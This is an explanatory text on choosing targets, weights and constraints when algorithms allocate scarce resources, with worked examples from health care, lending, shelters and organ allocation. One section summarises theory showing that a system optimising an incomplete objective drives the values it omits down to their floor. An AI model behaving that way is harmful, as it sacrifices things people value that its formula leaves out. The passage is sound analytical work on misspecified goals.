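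The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of health need. It automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

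At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but it underestimated Black patients' illness because they cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors could all have led Black patients to receive less care.

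To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Proportion of group who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
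| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. The three algorithms otherwise performed similarly, so a designer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have missed the difference.

A separate simulation in the study replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%, the study's best-known figure. The simulation used illnesses that the patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance, so a hospital should not expect to reach 46.5% by changing the algorithm's target.

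Human review did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, so it was not limited to one hospital. At equal scores, Black patients in this larger group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

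The new target is still a proxy. Doctors can only record the conditions they diagnose, so if Black patients see doctors less often, a count of conditions may understate their illness too. More fundamentally, the hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest health needs. The study showed that costs are a biased measure of illness, but it did not test whether illness is a good measure of how much a patient would benefit.

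### How available data settle a target

Predicting costs was reasonable in some ways, since one of the programme's aims was to save money and insurers already had detailed cost data. Passi and Barocas saw how this kind of convenience can determine a target when they followed a car-loan project at a company they call CarCorp. CarCorp collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car and sells those details to dealers. It wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads.

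The staff disagreed about what made a lead good, but they settled on whether a particular dealer would be willing to finance the customer. Measuring that would have required data on dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about 10% of leads, and only as overlapping ranges from different suppliers. The business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chance of getting a loan. The team therefore came to define a good lead as a person with a score above 500, which made the data easier to handle because it needed only two groups.

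Even this target proved too hard to predict. Many customers were between 476 and 525, and the model was barely better than chance at predicting which side of 500 they were on. The team could have bought better data, but couldn't tell beforehand whether the data would help, and decided against it. The project stopped two months later.

Each step was a practical response to a problem with the data, but together they changed who would be served. If the company had matched customers with dealers, almost everyone would have had some chance of a loan. With a cut-off at 500, people below it might never reach a dealer, even though some dealers had probably financed people like them before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was clearly fairer, since it would also have reproduced the dealers' prejudices. But they found that data and costs shaped the choice much more than anyone's values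 did.

### How can a designer test a proxy?

A designer can start by listing every substitution between what matters and what the data contain. In the hospital, illness stood in for benefit, and cost stood in for illness. For each one, the designer should ask whose need would be missed. If the health agency measured general health by counting clinic visits, people who lived far from a clinic would look healthier than they were.

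The comparison that exposed the hospital algorithm works for other proxies too. Let R be the score, H an independent measure of need, and B and W two groups. The score treats the groups alike in this respect if

E[H | R, B] = E[H | R, W]

which means that people with the same score have the same average need, whichever group they belong to. H must not be the proxy itself. The hospital algorithm would have passed if H had been cost. When nobody has measured H for everyone, the agency could examine a random sample of people from each district, which would cost far less than a full survey.

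Designers can also swap the target for a plausible alternative and see who gets selected. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a free tool that demonstrates this with hiring. Users define a "good" employee in two ways by weighting five mental traits, such as memory and attention. The tool trains a model on each definition, using real people's test results, and shows how the two sets of selected applicants differ by gender, age, education and nationality. Gala and colleagues report that the differences are often large. The employees are hypothetical, so the results aren't evidence about real hiring, but an organisation can adapt the code to its own data. If two targets select very different people, somebody with the authority to choose between them should do so openly.

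If a proxy is based on areas, the designer can recalculate it with another year's data or different boundaries. A district whose rank changes sharply needs a closer look before anyone relies on the ranking. People who know the area should also see the map, as they did in Guinea. Letting them change it by hand creates an opportunity for favouritism, so they should have to record their reasons.

None of these checks shows whether the people with the highest scores would gain the most. Even a score that predicted illness perfectly would put Ana ahead of Ben. The designer also needs evidence about the effect of the resource, ideally from a trial that compares similar people with and without it.

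## What does a formula do when priorities are left out?

If the health agency agrees to count both cases and deaths, the analyst still needs λ, the number of averted cases worth one averted death. Any formula that adds the two outcomes implies a value for λ, even if nobody chose one.

With the formula "cases averted + λ × deaths averted", one course is worth

A: 0.20 + 0.005λ

B: 0.06 + 0.02λ

C: 0.10 + 0.015λ

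The solver starts with the district where a course is worth most, which is A at low values of λ. A course is worth as much in B as in A when 0.015λ = 0.14, or λ ≈ 9.33, and as much in C as in A when 0.01λ = 0.10, or λ = 10.

| λ | Courses for A | Courses for B | Courses for C | Cases averted | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9.33 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 5 |
| 9.33 to 10 | 400 | 600 | 0 | 116 | 14 |
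| Above 10 | 0 | 600 | 400 | 76 | 18 |

The agency may not need an exact figure. If the director is sure that a death is at least as bad as 50 cases, that settles the allocation. Near the thresholds, though, even a small change in λ matters. For example, raising it from 9 to 11 takes all 1,000 courses away from A. The analyst can use a structured method to ask people for such a number, but the solver will produce an allocation either way.

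### Weights that nobody chose

The simplest way to combine cases and deaths is to add them. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, mentions the unweighted sum as something people might fall back on when they have no idea what the weights are. Here, the unweighted sum sets λ to 1, so a death counts the same as a case and A gets everything. Hardly anyone would defend that trade-off if they saw it written down. The value of λ also depends on the units. An analyst who added cases per 100 courses to deaths per 1,000 courses would set λ to 10.

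A more careful analyst might notice that the case numbers are much larger than the death numbers, put both on a common scale, and weight them "equally". There are several common ways to do this, and they give different results.

| Rescaling | Implied λ | Who gets the courses |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the average of the three districts | 12 ÷ 1.33 = 9 | A gets all of them |
| Set the lowest district to 0 and the highest to 1 | 14 ÷ 1.5 = 9.33 | A and B tie for first place |
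| Divide by the highest district | 20 ÷ 2 = 10 | B gets 600, and A and C tie for the rest |

In the last row, the formula doesn't determine which district gets the remaining 400 courses. The solver will still pick one, perhaps based on the order of the rows in a spreadsheet. Choosing A would avert 40 more cases, and choosing C would avert 4 more deaths.

Rescaling also makes λ depend on which districts are on the list. Suppose the agency adds a tiny district D, with 10 eligible people, where 100 courses would avert 5 cases and 4 deaths. The highest figure for deaths averted rises from 2 to 4, so dividing by the highest district's figure sets λ to 5. D gets 10 courses, A gets 990, and B loses all 600 of its courses, even though nobody has learned anything new about A or B or changed their mind about how bad a death is.

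Even deliberately chosen weights may not have the intended effect. In an extreme case, if every district had the same death rate, cases would decide the order even if deaths carried 90% of the weight. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) examines composite indices, which combine several indicators into one score. It measures an indicator's importance by how much the variance of the scores would be expected to fall if the indicator were fixed, and finds that this often differs from the indicator's stated weight. For most of the indices, no set of weights would have given the indicators their intended importance.

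The choice of method does not always matter much. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) compares methods using ten fictitious countries and five indicators. Thirteen of 16 alternatives had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.99 with a plain average, and most changes in rank were at the margins or affected countries with unbalanced profiles. Two methods that derive the weights from the data had correlations of only about 0.55. Because the data are invented, these results are weak evidence of the size of the effect in practice. But small changes in rank matter more in allocation than in a league table, because a district that drops one place can lose its entire allocation. A and B also have very unbalanced profiles, like some of the countries whose ranks changed.

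### Weights on people

The formula with λ compares outcomes, but it also contains a judgement about people, because it gives an averted death in C the same weight as one in B even though people in C are in worse general health. This is the utilitarian approach, which adds up the benefits regardless of who receives them.

One alternative is to give priority to the worse off, so that the same benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who has less. The extreme version is maximin, which ranks allocations only by how well off the worst-off person is. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, summarise the philosopher John Rawls's argument for it. People choosing a policy without knowing who they will be could not rationally accept being the worst off, unless they would have been even worse off under every other policy. Rawls meant this argument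 for the design of social institutions, so using it to allocate a treatment stretches it.

Giving priority to the worse off is different from equality. Chen and Hooker point out that a measure of inequality can improve just as much when money moves between millionaires as when it moves to the very poor.

A family of formulas called alpha-fairness connects the utilitarian sum with maximin. If uᵢ is how well off person i ends up, the formula to maximise is

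W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

W = Σ log uᵢ, for α = 1

The formula is the utilitarian sum when α is 0, and it approaches maximin as α grows towards infinity. The case α = 1 is called proportional fairness. According to *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024), Mo and Walrand introduced the general formula in 2000 to control congestion in computer networks.

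Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, show how to use it to select people for a scarce resource. If person i has a level of wellbeing b without the resource and b + a with it, selecting that person raises W by

Δᵢ = [(a + b)^(1−α) − b^(1−α)] / (1−α)

or by log(a + b) − log b if α is 1. The best choice is to select the people with the largest Δ until the resource runs out.

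Ana and Ben are the two patients in district C competing for one course. Wellbeing here means the chance of surviving the year, which the course would raise from 0.60 to 0.62 for Ana and from 0.90 to 0.96 for Ben.

| α | Δ for Ana | Δ for Ben | Who gets the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.060 | Ben |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.065 | Ben |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.069 | Ben |
| 3 | 0.088 | 0.075 | Ana |

The switch happens at an α of about 2.6. Chen and Hooker's interpretation of α helps explain why. A small gain for the worse-off person is worth (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α times the same gain for the better-off person, where uⱼ is the better-off person's level and uᵢ is the worse-off person's. For Ana and Ben, that is 1.5^α, which is 2.25 when α is 2 and about 3.4 when α is 3. Ben stands to gain three times as much as Ana, so his advantage disappears between those two values of α.

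An agency that picks α = 3 has still not fully specified its priorities, because the result also depends on where the wellbeing scale starts. The formula needs positive numbers, and Chen and colleagues note that an analyst can shift the scale upwards if necessary. Adding 1 to every level of wellbeing would not change a utilitarian's choice, but with α = 3 it would give the course back to Ben, because 1.90 is proportionally much closer to 1.60 than 0.90 is to 0.60.

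The bigger practical problem is that α means nothing outside the formula. A health officer can think about how many cases are as bad as a death, but probably has no opinion on whether α should be 2 or 3. Chen and Hooker prefer a parameter in the same units as wellbeing, building on an earlier rule by Hooker and Williams. Under that rule, people have priority if their wellbeing is within a chosen distance of the lowest, such as 10 percentage points of survival. Choosing the distance is still a value judgement, but people can discuss it.

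If the agency is willing to hold a lottery, α can set the odds. *Fair Prophets* (2026) gives an example with one resource that is worth 1 to one person and 2 to another. The utilitarian rule always gives it to the second person, for an expected total of 2. With α at 1, they have equal chances and the expected total is 1.5. As α approaches infinity, the maximin end, the first person's chance rises to two thirds. Each person then has an expected benefit of 2/3, and the expected total falls to 1.33.

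The right weights may also depend on how scarce the resource is. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, start from medical triage guidelines, which often favour the sickest patients in normal times but those most likely to survive in a crisis. Switching between two rules at a simple threshold can lead to a contradiction. Suppose one ventilator would raise a weak patient's chance of survival from 0.30 to 0.45, or a stronger patient's from 0.60 to 0.90. The hospital uses the utilitarian rule, which maximises average survival, when welfare is below 0.5, and otherwise uses maximin, which maximises the lowest chance of survival. Under the utilitarian rule, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and average survival is 0.60, which is high enough to require maximin. Under maximin, the weaker patient gets it and the lowest chance is 0.45, which is low enough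 to require the utilitarian rule.

Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the level of welfare that determines the weights to equal the level that those weights produce. In their simplest version, welfare v solves

v = (1 − v) × average survival + v × lowest survival

This gives about 0.46 for treating the stronger patient and 0.49 for treating the weaker one, so the weaker patient gets the ventilator. In a larger population with too few ventilators for all the weak patients, someone remains at 0.30 whatever the hospital does. The lowest level is then the same under either plan, so the plan with the higher average scores better and the stronger patients go first. Plain maximin has a related weakness, because it ranks the plans equally if the worst-off group is larger than the supply. Chen and Hooker use a refinement that compares the second-worst-off person when the worst-off are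 tied, then the third, and so on.

### Strict ranking or fixed shares?

Every course within a district does the same amount of good, so each value of λ puts the districts in a strict order, apart from ties. The first district is served in full before the second gets anything. Many public agencies rank categories of people directly rather than by outcomes, while others reserve a share for each category. Moon and Guha (2026) compare the two systems in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*.

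Let S be the supply, nᵢ the number of people in category i, and Nᵢ the total number in the first i categories. Under strict ranking, the chance that someone in category i receives the resource is

Pᵢ = 1, if Nᵢ ≤ S

Pᵢ = (S − Nᵢ₋₁) / nᵢ, if Nᵢ₋₁ < S < Nᵢ

Pᵢ = 0, if Nᵢ₋₁ ≥ S

Under fixed shares, each category has a weight wᵢ, and the chance is

Pᵢ = min(1, wᵢS / (nᵢW))

where W is the sum of the weights. Until a category has more courses than people, this is the allocation that a weighted version of α = 1 would choose between categories.

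Suppose the health agency either ranks the districts by general health (C, then A, then B) or reserves 40% of the courses for C, 40% for A and 20% for B. The table gives each eligible person's chance of getting a course as the supply shrinks.

| Courses | Ranking: C | Ranking: A | Ranking: B | Shares: C | Shares: A | Shares: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 33% |
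| 500 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 20% | 17% |
| 250 | 62.5% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 8% |

Under strict ranking, the first cut comes entirely from A, and C loses nothing until A has nothing left. Under fixed shares, every district loses the same proportion. A and C have equal shares, but C has fewer people, so someone in C always has 2.5 times the chance that someone in A has. That ratio is another weight, which the agency might not have noticed.

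The systems also differ when more people become eligible. With 1,000 courses, each new patient in C takes a course from A under strict ranking, while under fixed shares new patients in C only reduce the chances of others in C.

Moon and Guha apply both systems to shelter data from a large North American city. Strict ranking places families above single adults for housing, while fixed shares give families 70% of the places and single adults 30%, a split the researchers chose arbitrarily. Refugee claimants are more likely than other shelter users to be in families. With housing for only 5% of the shelter population, strict ranking would house 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of everyone else. Refugee claimants' chance of being housed would therefore be about one percentage point higher, which is a relative difference of 26%. Fixed shares would reduce that relative difference to 13%.

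They argue that policymakers may look at the small absolute gap while people in the shelter experience the relative one. They also warn that relative gaps can become "explosive" when resources are very scarce. This is true when a group has almost no members in the top category, but in the shelter data the ratio levels off once only families are being housed. Neither measure shows which system is better, because the model omits how much housing would help each person. If families benefit much more, a larger gap might be justified.

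The model also assumes a single round of allocation, fixed weights, and an equal chance for everyone in the same category. Under fixed shares, it leaves any surplus unused. If the health agency had 2,000 courses, enough for everyone, C's share would be 800 courses for 400 people. The other 400 courses would go unused while 400 people in A and B went without. A real agency would presumably pass them on, but someone has to add that rule to the formula.

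### When the formula omits something people value

Leaving an outcome out of the formula gives it a weight of zero. If the health agency counts only cases, it averts 5 deaths, the fewest possible when all 1,000 courses are used. If it counts only deaths, it averts 76 cases, again the fewest possible. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. The paper is about AI systems that pursue an incomplete goal, but the mathematics also applies to other kinds of optimisation.

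In the model, the state of the world consists of L attributes that people value, and true utility U increases with each one. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. A machine receives a formula that counts only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise the formula's score.

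Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, the machine could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts toward its score. The score would rise, so the state could not have been final.

This need not be a disaster, since the omitted attributes might matter little or have a high floor. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit, meaning that full optimisation will bring true utility down to or below any given level u, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete formula exactly when, for every u, the states that are within the resource limit and have utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that exceeds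 the resource limit or has utility below u. Diminishing returns to every attribute, along with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this.

Neth illustrates the role of the floor with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, each good has a floor of 0, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A formula that counts only happiness leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. A society that started with 3 of each would see its true utility fall from 6 to 4.25. One that started with 2 of each would gain slightly, from 4 to 4.25, despite losing all its beauty.

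Neth concludes that the compactness condition is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee a loss when the floor is high, and too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted good is above its floor today and that every possible state with that good at its floor is worse than today's. When this condition holds, optimising the incomplete formula must eventually make things worse. This seems a more useful test for a public agency, which can ask whether it would accept losing an uncounted service completely in return for the best possible result on everything it counts.

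A formula can include every attribute and still fail if it trades them off at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study formulas that increase with everything people value but trade the attributes off differently. They show that for any state in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, some such formula would lead there, even if it is the one of these states that people like least. In their example, a restaurant's software counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet may sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The result doesn't show that bad formulas are likely, but an analyst could easily write the unweighted sum in the running example. If a death is really as bad as 50 cases, giving everything to A is worth 450 averted cases, while the best plan is worth 976.

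### Do these assumptions hold in ordinary allocation?

Some of the theorems' assumptions clearly hold in resource allocation. Resources are scarce, and agencies value things they do not measure, which often compete with the things they do. The theorems also assume that optimisation runs to completion. Many processes reach that point only in the long run, if ever, but a solver reaches it immediately on a problem as small as the health agency's.

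Assuming that an omitted good can always be exchanged for a counted one is less realistic. A course given in A averts both cases and deaths, so an agency that ignores deaths still averts 5 of them. If one district had the highest rates for both, leaving out deaths would do no harm until that district had enough courses.

Unlimited damage is also implausible here, because the agency controls only 1,000 courses and, assuming the treatment is safe, even its worst plan is better than leaving them in a warehouse. The danger is greater when an algorithm redistributes something people already depend on. If the agency moved nurses out of maternity clinics to deliver the courses, and its formula counted only cases and deaths from this disease, maternity care could become much worse.

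Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two main remedies. The first is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any rise in the score is a real gain. The agency could do this for maternity care by forbidding the solver to move maternity nurses, but this approach only protects services that somebody has thought of. The second is to update the formula regularly so that it counts the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement for a while if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The two remedies can be combined by trading only the most valuable attribute against the least valuable one and holding the rest constant, which eventually leads to the best possible state.

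Neth objects that these remedies require people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, in which case they would hardly need an incomplete formula. A less demanding approach is to stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some theoretical support for restraint by proving that even a very incomplete objective can improve on the status quo if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough. The health agency could release 100 courses at a time and check the results before continuing. But finding out how many deaths each batch had averted might take months, and people in the other districts would have to wait for treatment in the meantime.

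## Which constraints must be known before the problem is solved?

An agency can settle its objective and its weights and still get a plan it cannot carry out. Suppose the director decides to avert as many deaths as possible. The solver assigns 600 courses to B and 400 to C, which should avert 18 deaths. But nobody has told the analyst that C's clinics have only enough nurses to give 200 courses before the stock expires.

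If the analyst had known about the shortage of nurses, the best plan would have been 600 courses for B, 200 for C and 200 for A, which averts 16 deaths. Instead, the agency sends 400 courses to C, where half of them expire, and averts 15 deaths. Two more people die because of the shortage, and a third dies because the model didn't include it.

Leaving out a constraint can raise the best score the solver finds but never lower it, because the solver has more allocations to choose from. Here the faulty model predicts 18 averted deaths and the correct one predicts 16, so an analyst who compared them by score would pick the faulty one.

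### Where constraints come from

Constraints have at least six sources, and the people who know about them rarely work in the same office.

| Source | Example | Who is likely to know | Result if the model omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and budget | The agency can afford to give only 900 of the 1,000 courses | Finance and purchasing staff | Some districts wait for courses that never come |
| Delivery capacity | C can give only 200 courses | Clinic managers and nurses in C | Courses sit in a storeroom |
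| Timing and spoilage | The stock expires in eight weeks | Pharmacists and warehouse staff | Courses expire before anyone uses them |
| Law | The agency may not favour people by where they live | Lawyers and regulators | A court blocks the plan |
| Guaranteed minimum shares | Every district gets at least 100 courses | Long-serving officials and district leaders | One district gets nothing |
| Willingness to take part | B contributes some of the stock and could withdraw it | B's leaders | The stock shrinks after the agency announces the plan |

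Supply, delivery and spoilage limits are mostly physical, so someone can check them by counting. The other constraints come from laws, promises or the possibility that people will refuse to cooperate. These are harder to check because an official may describe a custom as a fixed rule.

### Which limits deserve checking?

In the corrected plan, if C could deliver one more course, the agency would move one there from A. That course would avert 0.015 deaths instead of 0.005. Economists call this gain of 0.01 the shadow price of C's delivery limit, meaning the improvement in the objective from relaxing the limit by one unit. The other limits have shadow prices too.

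| Limit | Deaths averted by relaxing it by one |
|---|---|
| 600 eligible people in B | 0.015 |
| 200 courses of delivery capacity in C | 0.010 |
| 1,000 courses in total | 0.005 |
| 1,000 eligible people in A | 0 |

The analyst can decide which limits to check by multiplying each one's shadow price by its likely error. An error of 100 courses in C's delivery estimate could change the number of deaths by about one. An error of 20 people in B's eligibility list could change it by only 0.3, even though B's limit has the higher shadow price. The count for A could be wrong by hundreds without changing the plan, because A gets only 200 courses.

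Shadow prices hold only near the current plan. The shadow price of C's limit falls to zero once C can deliver 400 courses, because no eligible people remain there. Shadow prices also depend on the objective. If the director wanted to avert cases, A would get every course and C's supply of nurses would not matter. Each course that A could not deliver would then mean 0.10 fewer cases averted, even if the agency moved it to C.

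A limit that nobody has written down has no shadow price, but the analyst can still check a plan's assumptions. The original plan required B to deliver 600 courses and C to deliver 400, so those were the districts the analyst needed to call.

### Hard limits, soft limits and weights

C's delivery limit is hard if the agency cannot find more nurses. If it can hire temporary staff, the limit is soft, and the shadow price measures the value of the extra capacity. A nurse who could give 100 more courses in C would avert one more death.

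An agency can also choose whether to make a fairness goal hard or soft. Leaving C's nurses aside, suppose the agency wants A to get a reasonable share. It could require at least 200 courses for A. The solver would then take them from C, and the plan would avert 16 deaths instead of 18. Or the agency could express the goal as a weight by adding a bonus to the objective for every course given in A.

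| Bonus per course in A, in averted deaths | Courses for A | Courses for B | Courses for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.010 | 0 | 600 | 400 |
| 0.010 to 0.015 | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Above 0.015 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

No bonus reliably gives A 200 courses. At a bonus of exactly 0.010, A and C tie, and the solver divides 400 courses between them arbitrarily. If later courses in a district did less good than earlier ones, raising the bonus would shift the allocation more gradually.

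A third option is to make the minimum a soft constraint, with a penalty for each course A is short of 200. A still gets nothing if the penalty is below 0.010 and gets exactly 200 if it is higher.

The differences matter most when circumstances change. Suppose the supply falls to 600 courses. Without a minimum share for A, B would get all of them, averting 12 deaths. A hard minimum of 200 now takes courses from B instead of C, reducing the deaths averted to 9. The guarantee therefore results in three additional deaths, compared with two when the supply was 1,000, even though the total that could be averted is now smaller. A penalty of 0.012 would have secured the 200 courses at the larger supply but not at this one, because each course moved from B to A now results in 0.015 additional deaths. Unlike a hard constraint, a penalty limits how much the agency will sacrifice to protect A's share.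 The agency should therefore make a guarantee hard only if it would still want to keep it in a severe shortage.

Hard constraints can also contradict each other. If each district were guaranteed 250 courses, a supply of 600 could not satisfy them all, and the solver would find no plan. The analyst would notice this failure, but may not notice a missing constraint.

### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, proposed a general measure of what a fairness rule costs. If S is the largest total benefit that any allocation can achieve, and F is the total under the fair allocation, then

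price of fairness = (S − F) / S

The study examined two rules, max-min fairness and proportional fairness. Its version of max-min fairness divides each party's benefit by the most that party could get, then makes the worst-off party as well off as possible (maximin), breaking ties in favor of the next-worst-off party. Proportional fairness, which is alpha-fairness with α = 1, rejects a change if the percentage losses add up to more than the percentage gains.

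If a district's benefit is the number of deaths averted there, max-min fairness gives each district half of its maximum benefit. This is the equal coverage plan, which averts 11.5 deaths instead of 18, a loss of 36%. Proportional fairness gives each district about 333 courses and averts 13.3 deaths, a loss of 26%.

The main theorem limits how high the price can go. With n parties who could each get the same maximum benefit, the price is at most

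1 − (2√n − 1) / n for proportional fairness

1 − 4n / (n + 1)² for max-min fairness

| Parties | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |

Both limits approach 100% as the number of parties grows. They are worst cases, and the price of fairness in a particular problem can be much lower. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) tightens the limit for proportional fairness. The earlier limit was exact only when the number of parties was a square number.

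The health agency's prices of fairness exceed the limits for three parties because its districts' maximum benefits are unequal. With enough courses, B could avert 12 deaths but A only 5. For max-min fairness, Bertsimas and colleagues account for this by multiplying 4n / (n + 1)² by the ratio of the parties' average maximum benefit to the largest. This raises the agency's limit to 52%.

The theorem also assumes that any mixture of two possible outcomes is itself possible. Suppose two patients need a drug that barely works in half doses. Splitting a single dose equally between them would waste nearly all its value, so the price of fairness could be close to 100%. A coin toss avoids this by giving each patient an equal chance of the full dose.

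The loss from a rule depends on what the agency counts as a benefit. Equal coverage reduces averted deaths by 36% and averted cases by 31%. A large loss does not prove that a rule is wrong, since people may have good reasons to accept a lower total benefit.

### When a region would do better alone

Bertsimas and colleagues were partly responding to a problem in air traffic control. Flight delays added about $10 billion to US passenger airlines' direct operating costs in the year to September 2008. Researchers had developed scheduling methods that could greatly reduce this cost, but the industry had adopted few of them, apparently because some airlines would have done worse than under the existing system.

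In economics, a participation constraint requires that an arrangement leave nobody worse off than they would be outside it. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, applies this idea to regions deciding whether to share a waiting list for organs. In the model, patients and organs arrive at random times, patients leave if they wait too long, and an organ is wasted unless a compatible patient is waiting when it arrives. With separate lists, a region may discard an organ that someone elsewhere could have used. A shared list saves some of these organs, and Okada proves that it can always make every region better off.

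The policy with the highest total benefit may leave a region worse off than it would be alone. In one example, region 1 receives one organ for every two new patients, while region 2 receives one for every 30. A transplant is worth 2 to some patients and 1 to others. Maximising the total puts every higher-benefit patient ahead of every lower-benefit one. Most of region 2's patients are in the higher-benefit group, so they receive many of region 1's organs, which leaves region 1 worse off.

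Okada then adds a constraint that neither region's average benefit may fall below what that region would achieve alone. The solution uses a lottery when patients register, which places 46% of region 1's lower-benefit patients above region 2's higher-benefit patients and the rest below them. Dividing Okada's average benefits by the value of a transplant gives each group's chance of getting one.

| Patients | Separate lists | Shared list, each region protected | Shared list, each group protected |
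|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1, higher benefit | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| Region 1, lower benefit | 26% | 17% | 26% |
| Region 2, higher benefit | 4% | 11% | 10% |
| Region 2, lower benefit | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

When each region is protected, region 1's average benefit is the same as it would be alone, while region 2's nearly triples. The shadow price of region 1's constraint effectively doubles the value of each transplant there. This makes region 1's lower-benefit patients tie with region 2's higher-benefit patients, as a bonus of 0.010 makes A tie with C. This weight does not determine how to divide the organs between the tied groups, so the policy needs the lottery.

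The regional guarantee still leaves region 1's lower-benefit patients worse off than they were with separate lists. Protecting every group separately prevents this but reduces the total benefit by 4.4%. A designer therefore needs to know whether the guarantee is for regions or for the patients within them.

Okada also applies the model to US kidney data from 2023, using the 11 regions of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which writes the country's allocation rules. A single list that treats all patients alike produces 2.58% more transplants than separate regional lists, but four regions do worse than they would alone. In the worst-affected region, the chance of a transplant falls by 34 percentage points. Adding participation constraints protects all 11 regions without reducing the number of transplants.

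The constraints do not reduce the total benefit here because this version assumes that every patient benefits equally, so moving a kidney between regions does not change it. Okada also assumes, rather than measures, a 20% chance that a kidney suits any given patient. The model is presented as a benchmark, not a description of the actual system. In practice, a region would also have a reason to exaggerate what it could achieve alone.

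### Constraints that are only habits

Some constraints survive because nobody has asked what they are for. US kidney policy long gave priority to patients in the same donation service area or region as the donor. *Elimination of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation Policy* (Castro, 2019) explains that the service areas were drawn up to show where each organ procurement organisation had to recover organs, and the regions were for administration. Neither was designed for sharing organs fairly. Estimated median waits for a kidney ranged from 1.28 to 10.52 years, depending on the place.

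People had objected to this for decades. In 1987, a federal task force argued that organs were a national resource and that "accidents of geography" should not decide who gets them. According to the Federal Register (1998), one purpose of the country's transplant law was a nationwide system, as far as technology allowed. Yet OPTN did not remove the old boundaries from liver allocation until 2020, after a process that *The Geography of Life and Death* (Moore and Weimer) describes as taking eight years. Kidney allocation followed in 2021.

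Optimisation does not necessarily remove the habit of relying on existing boundaries. One proposal was to have a computer draw better districts for organ distribution, using the existing service areas as building blocks. Castro (2018), in *Frameworks for Organ Distribution*, calls this approach "fundamentally flawed" because the areas vary so much in size and population.

The boundaries were partly a proxy for real limits, though. Organs deteriorate in cold storage, flights are expensive, and surgeons who travel to collect organs are not available to transplant them. OPTN's kidney committee first proposed replacing the boundaries with a circle of 500 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. It reduced the radius to 250 after people raised concerns about transport and wasted organs during public comment.

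The circle has a clearer purpose than the old boundaries, but it is still a hard limit. Two equally urgent patients a mile or two apart, on opposite sides of the line, can have very different chances of receiving the organ. The kidney policy also awards points for being close to the donor, with one point equal to about a year of waiting, but these points cannot rank a patient outside the circle above one inside it. OPTN (2024) set out plans to replace the hard boundaries in kidney allocation with a single score that includes distance as one of several factors.

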